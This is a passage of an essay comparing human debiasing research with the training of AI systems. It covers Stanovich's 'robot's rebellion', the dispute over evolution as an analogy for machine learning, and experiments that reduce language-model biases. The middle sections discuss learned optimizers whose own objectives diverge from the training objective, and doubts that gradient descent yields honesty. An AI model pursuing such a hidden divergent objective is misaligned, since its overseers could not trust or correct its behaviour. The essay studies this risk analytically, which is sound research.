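| Five-minute lessons on trick problems | Researchers | Researchers explained it |
| Ben Yagoda's attempt to reduce his own biases | Psychologists | Nisbett's course taught the rules |
| The person in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment who kept misjudging areas in one direction | The learner | The experimenters gave the true area after each guess |
| The few people who solved the bat-and-ball problem without help during 50 practice problems | The learners | Arithmetic |

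The people in the last row came closest to retraining themselves, but most people who got the same practice never found the answer. The researchers also kept presenting the trick, which does not happen in daily life.

The bat-and-ball problem is unusual because anyone can check an answer by adding up the two prices. Someone who overestimates the length of the Danube after hearing a high number can't tell how much of the error came from that number, even after looking up the true length. Self-correction should therefore be easiest for errors that a simple check reveals.

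People can also choose their own aim and find a teacher, as Yagoda did, or record their forecasts and score them later. The teachers are human too, and people with the same inherited habits worked out the rules of probability over centuries, partly by criticising one another. Humanity as a group has therefore retrained itself to some extent, even if individuals rarely manage it alone.

### Stanovich's rebellion

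Even a person who finds an error without help uses a brain that natural selection built. The judgment that an intuition needs overriding might have the same faults as the intuition, and so might any further judgment used to check it.

Stanovich argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that people can escape the control of their genes. He starts from the biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators (things that copy themselves, such as genes) and vehicles (the bodies that carry them). Selection favours vehicles that get their genes copied, whether or not this is good for the vehicles. Stanovich calls people robots to make this idea disturbing enough to motivate reform. He uses "rebellion" to mean the insights and changes in thinking that would let people "define their own autonomous goals".

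According to Sven Walter's 2006 review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, selection gave people fast, automatic responses, but these could not cope with more complicated problems, so it also produced a flexible analytic system. In this account, the analytic system can recognise when an automatic response leads to something that a person, on reflection, does not want. For example, a taste for fat helped our ancestors store energy, but someone who wants a long life can override it when fatty food is easy to get.

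A person's considered goals may not be good for them either, because those goals may come from memes, pieces of culture that spread because they are good at spreading. Stanovich therefore wants people to examine their desires as well as their actions. For example, someone might want another slice of chocolate cake but, after thinking about it, wish they didn't want it.

This is a good answer to the claim that people must serve the criterion that shaped them. A method of reasoning can be sound whatever process built the brain that uses it. One of Stanovich's examples is a choice between two insurance policies. The first costs $80 a month, or $960 a year, and covers everything. The second costs $40 a month, or $480 a year, but the customer also pays up to $400 a year towards any claims, so the most it can cost is $880. Many people prefer the first, but anyone who does the sum can see that it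 costs more whatever happens.

The reply leaves out what makes someone do the sum. They have to suspect their first preference and care about getting the choice right, and those dispositions also have causes. Stanovich (2011) discusses the evolutionary origins of a "master rationality motive" in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*. So on his account, people who reflect use one inherited part of their minds to correct another.

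That works only if the two parts don't fail together. Suppose again that 40% of first answers are wrong and that thinking corrects three-quarters of these errors, which reduces the error rate to 10%. If a person thinks only when an answer feels doubtful, and only one wrong answer in ten does, they will reconsider 4 of the 40 wrong answers in every 100 and correct 3, leaving 37. A written rule or a critical colleague can help because neither relies on the person's own feeling of doubt.

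Walter raises a different problem. It is easy to see how a taste for fat once helped genes spread, but unclear how genes benefit when someone prefers a lottery with 8 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10. Selection may have favoured quick judgments in general, with errors like this as a side effect. In that case, the error did not help the genes either, so a person who learns to compare the odds is not acting against the genes' interests. Much of the debiasing evidence concerns such errors, so it provides little support for the idea that training can make people act against those interests.

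Walter also objects that analytic skill alone isn't enough to pass a statistics course, because the student has to learn probability. Stanovich's later emphasis on mindware addresses this objection. Thimbleby, in *Break the shackles of genes and memes*, puts more hope in adapting society and computers to human needs than in rebelling against human nature.

### The dispute over evolution and machine training

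Step 4 depends on how closely natural selection resembles the training of AI systems. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used evolution to illustrate a possible danger. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but only its designer was an optimizer. Gradient descent is an optimizer too, and it might produce a network that is also one, with an objective of its own. If so:

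chosen network = the network whose behaviour scores best on the training objective

behaviour of a network = the behaviour that scores best on that network's own objective

Training therefore selects for behaviour and affects the network's objective only indirectly. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well. They behave differently only when a maze contains a blue door and some other red object.

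Humans are an example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer, evolution. People care about food and company, which used to go with reproduction, but few care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. Caring directly about genes would have been impractical. A child who stubbed a toe would have had to work out that the injury slightly reduced the chance of reproducing twenty years later.

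Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They note that evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, a difference that critics have emphasized. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes the algorithm that an AI uses to play Pac-Man from the learning algorithm that improves it. In evolution, the brain's algorithm corresponds to the Pac-Man-playing algorithm, and natural selection corresponds to the learning algorithm.

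But brains also learn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and whatever individuals learned is lost unless culture passes it on. Developers don't train AI systems this way. Pope also treats ancient and modern people as the results of separate training runs, because a modern brain learns from modern surroundings from birth. He therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained people for an ancient environment and then moved them to a modern one.

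*The evolution argument sucks* argues that evolution is more like choosing a network's architecture and learning settings than training the network itself. It accepts that a process can select agents by one criterion and produce agents that aim at something else. But it argues that anyone who wants to know more than this should study AI systems, just as someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would look at that war rather than the average of all wars.

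The analogy's defenders accept some of these differences but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection was limited to about 750 megabytes of DNA, which favoured simple solutions. They suggest that being a real friend was a simple way to look like a good one. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters, which can store far more patterns, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect it to produce the same honesty or friendship.

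If the critics are right, the debiasing experiments may be more relevant to AI than the evolutionary argument suggests. Pope considers learning within a lifetime more informative than evolution, though he calls that a very low bar. On that view, a lesson that changes a student's old habit is comparable to further training of a network that already has habits, whether or not the student inherited the habit.

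Retraining a person still differs greatly from retraining a neural network. A teacher can change a student's brain only through what the student sees and hears, while developers can change a network's parameters directly. But people also keep learning without a teacher. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with amnesia, who remember the distant past but not yesterday's conversation. Developers can retrain such a model, but it can do little to retrain itself.

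### Retraining language models

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to favour whatever answer a user suggested and produce reasoning to support it. They recorded its reasoning on questions without a suggestion, then trained it to give the same reasoning when the prompt suggested an answer. On new tasks, this reduced the bias by 86%. It also reduced eight biases not used in the training by an average of 37%, compared with 12% for a model given similar extra training without the suggestions. These reductions ranged from 71% when the prompt included a worked example with a wrong answer to 5% for a bias caused by the order of two options, where the comparison model did just as well. When the training used only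 one wording of the suggestion, the average reduction across the eight biases was 20%. The researchers chose which bias to train against, but didn't need to know the right answers to the questions.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where language models get biases such as framing and anchoring. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions and responses. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But the groups were only weakly separated, scoring 0.10 by pretraining and 0.03 by fine-tuning data on a scale where 1 means complete separation. The two original models also had different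 architectures, which could explain part of the result. The findings don't conflict with the success of Chua and colleagues, because this fine-tuning wasn't meant to remove biases, and a bias can come mainly from pretraining and still respond to later training aimed at it.

### Which conclusions carry over

The basic claim that an agent can lose a habit its optimizer gave it also applies to AI. Language models are better evidence for it than people are, because everything they learned came from training, so there is much less doubt about where their biases came from.

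The difficulties of testing don't depend on human psychology, so they also apply to other agents. For example, Chua and colleagues tested their model only with wrong suggestions. A model that had learned to reject every suggestion would also have scored well, much as overcorrection may have improved people's scores on some debiasing questionnaires. Some suggestions in training were correct, which should have discouraged this, but including correct suggestions in the test would have made it more convincing. Similarly, any agent that learns the value of checking only from the checks it makes can keep underestimating that value.

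The measurements apply only to people. That people lost a third of their improvement in two months is no reason to expect the same of a network, since its parameters stay the same until someone changes them. People's dislike of effort and limited working memory may also have no close equivalent in a machine. The lessons for people did not carry over to other kinds of problem, while GPT-3.5 improved on several biases it had not been trained on. This difference is hard to interpret because most of those biases came from misleading material in the prompt, so learning to ignore such material could have helped with several of them at once.

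The human evidence gives little reason to expect an isolated agent to correct its own policy. An agent that can check its answers independently seems more likely to succeed, as does a group whose members criticise one another and preserve what they learn. Experiments are needed to test whether AI systems in either situation improve how they decide when to think.

None of this shows that an agent would change its goals. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about systems with the wrong objectives, whereas most debiasing courses try to improve people's judgment without changing their aims. Someone who learns to compare insurance policies still wants to save money. Similarly, an AI system that learned when to think harder might become better at pursuing whatever objective it already had.
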